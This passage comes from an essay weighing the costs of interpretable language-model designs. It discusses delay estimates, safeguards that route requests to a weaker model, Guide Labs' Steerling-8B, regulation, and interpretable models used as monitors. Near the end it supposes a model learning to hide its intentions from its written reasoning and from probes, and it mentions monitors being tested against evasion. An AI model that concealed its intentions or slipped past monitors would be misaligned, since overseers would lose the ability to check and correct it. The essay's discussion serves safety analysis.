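| Delay to pretraining | 6 weeks | 1.6 |
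| Proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | 2.3 to 3.5 |
| Design that loses 5 points | 4.3 months | 5.0 |

The first three figures are upper limits, because other work continues during a delay. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research while pretraining was delayed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This estimate doesn't measure Anthropic's lag behind its rivals, but it suggests that a six-week delay can set progress back by much less than six weeks.

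A delay also leaves Anthropic free to train the same model later, using whatever it learned in the meantime. A lab that chooses an interpretable design gives up some capability in every model it trains that way. It can't recover that capability later by changing a setting, and would have to train a new model from the start.

Anthropic has come closer to accepting a loss on particular tasks. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes. Customers who made those requests got worse answers than Fable 5 could have given. If this happened to 1% of requests and the weaker model scored 20 points lower on them, the average score would fall by only 0.2 points.

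Unlike an interpretable design, safeguards let a lab choose which tasks are affected. Anthropic can aim its safeguards at requests it considers dangerous, loosen them if they catch too many harmless ones, and keep the full model for its own use. An interpretable design makes the model worse at whichever tasks its constraint affects, which may be rare languages or long proofs, and the lab may not find out until customers complain.

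The closest precedent is DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in one language, which the company kept in a flagship model despite a slight loss on a coding benchmark. The comparison is limited because users could see the benefit of that reward, while few customers will ever look at a model's neurons.

So labs have shown that they will accept some loss for the sake of safety when the loss is small, temporary or under their control. A design that consistently lowered a model's index score by about a point, and clearly helped with safety, would be within that range. A 5-point loss would be about three times the loss from the pretraining delay, if that delay is taken at face value, and it would recur with every model.

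### A company that sells interpretability

Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, sells readable computation. According to Madsen and colleagues, the model can trace any group of generated tokens to the parts of the prompt that affected them, to concepts, and to similar passages in the training data. A customer who finds a fault can then strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model. For example, an insurer might notice that the model uses a concept related to nationality when summarizing claims, find the training passages behind it, and suppress the concept.

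Madsen and colleagues dispute that interpretability makes models less capable. The concept module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and they estimate that it would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's. This is a fair argument that the overhead would be small, if the list of concepts doesn't need to grow with the model, but it is little evidence of whether the model loses ability.

Customers compare Steerling-8B with the best model available at the same price, not with a matched baseline. They don't care whether a low score comes from its concepts, its data or its smaller training budget. That limits Guide Labs to buyers who need an explanation and whose task an 8-billion-parameter model can already do well.

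Buyers would also have to check whether suppressing a concept removed the information it carried. An insurer that suppressed "nationality" couldn't assume so, because other concepts could leak the same information, and many concepts have no names.

### Regulated industries

Banks, insurers and hospitals seem like natural customers for interpretable models, because they often have to justify decisions. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons.

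But a duty to explain a decision doesn't require an interpretable language model. A lender that decides from income, debts and payment history can use a small scoring model, which Rudin's work suggests would be about as accurate as a complicated one. If some of the evidence is in letters or bank statements, an ordinary language model can read them and fill in a form, and the scoring model can decide from the form. The form works like a concept bottleneck, but it is outside the language model, so it doesn't reduce the model's performance. Staff can check each entry against the document it came from.

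The arrangement doesn't work when nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. A doctor who asks for a second opinion on an unusual case wants the model to identify relevant facts that a form would leave out. An interpretable language model could be worth a higher price in such cases, but they are also where a loss of rare knowledge would do the most harm.

### Could governments make everyone pay?

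If only one lab adopts a design that makes its models less capable, it loses customers to its rivals. If every lab has to adopt the design, each loses the same capability and their order stays roughly the same. Customers still get weaker models, but no lab loses business by going first. This is the usual argument for regulating safety measures that reduce capability, and Amodei makes a version of it for pacing. Besides the wait of 60 to 90 days, he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. These measures govern what a lab tests and when it may proceed, but leave the choice of architecture to the lab.

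A national rule would bind only the companies within its reach. If US models are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, a design that delays US labs by four months would use up a third to two thirds of that lead. A design that sets labs back by three years would need an international agreement. Lifland similarly argues that making the risk from AI very small would mean slowing its development for many years, far longer than the US lead, and so probably requires a deal with China. Amodei seems more hopeful about what the US can do alone, and opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

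Lawmakers would also have to define interpretability, and current measures are easy to satisfy without making a model interpretable. SoLU would have met a rule that 60% of neurons must have a clear meaning, though it may hide features where the raters didn't look. A lab could meet a rule about the share of each prediction that passes through concepts by letting the concepts carry information beyond their stated meanings. Requiring a result would make more sense, such as outside evaluators being able to find a behaviour planted in a copy of the model, with labs free to choose the method. Many would probably choose post-hoc tools.

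### The case for adopting one anyway

All of this counts against building a flagship model with a design that reduces its performance. The best argument for doing so is that easier methods could fail when labs need them most. If a model learns to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, and probes find only what someone thought to look for, a lab may wish it had built a model that people could check thoroughly. By then it would be too late to add the constraint.

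How persuasive this is depends partly on what one expects safety research to achieve. In the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic complains that much of the field no longer even tries to solve misalignment. The critic quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who thinks mostly about "relatively cheap interventions that AI companies could implement to reduce risk" on a low budget. Another commenter replies that nearly all progress comes from partial steps. On a low budget, post-hoc tools are clearly the better choice, because they work on existing models and a lab can drop them if they disappoint. Someone who believes that only a deep understanding of AI will keep it safe should be willing to give up far more for a readable model, but only if the design delivers that understanding. One reason to doubt that it will is that some weight-sparse circuits turned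 out not to match the whole model's behaviour.

Labs can avoid most of this dispute by keeping interpretable models out of their main products. They wouldn't lose customers over a small model trained only for research. If a lab spent 1% of a $100 million training budget on an interpretable model, and the design needed 100 times the compute, the result would be equivalent to an ordinary model that cost $10,000. That is tiny, but OpenAI's sparse models were tiny too, and researchers used one of them to find a mistake with nested brackets that ordinary models also make.

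Labs could also use interpretable models for narrow tasks. A model that only screens messages for fraud, or decides whether another model's action needs human approval, doesn't need to know about minor politicians or write good code. Its developer can measure how much worse it does on that one task and ignore the rest. A weak monitor may miss what a stronger model does, so the developer would have to test it against attempts to get past it as well as on ordinary cases. The developer should run the same tests on an ordinary monitor of the same price, since a readable monitor that misses more fraud may still be the worse choice.
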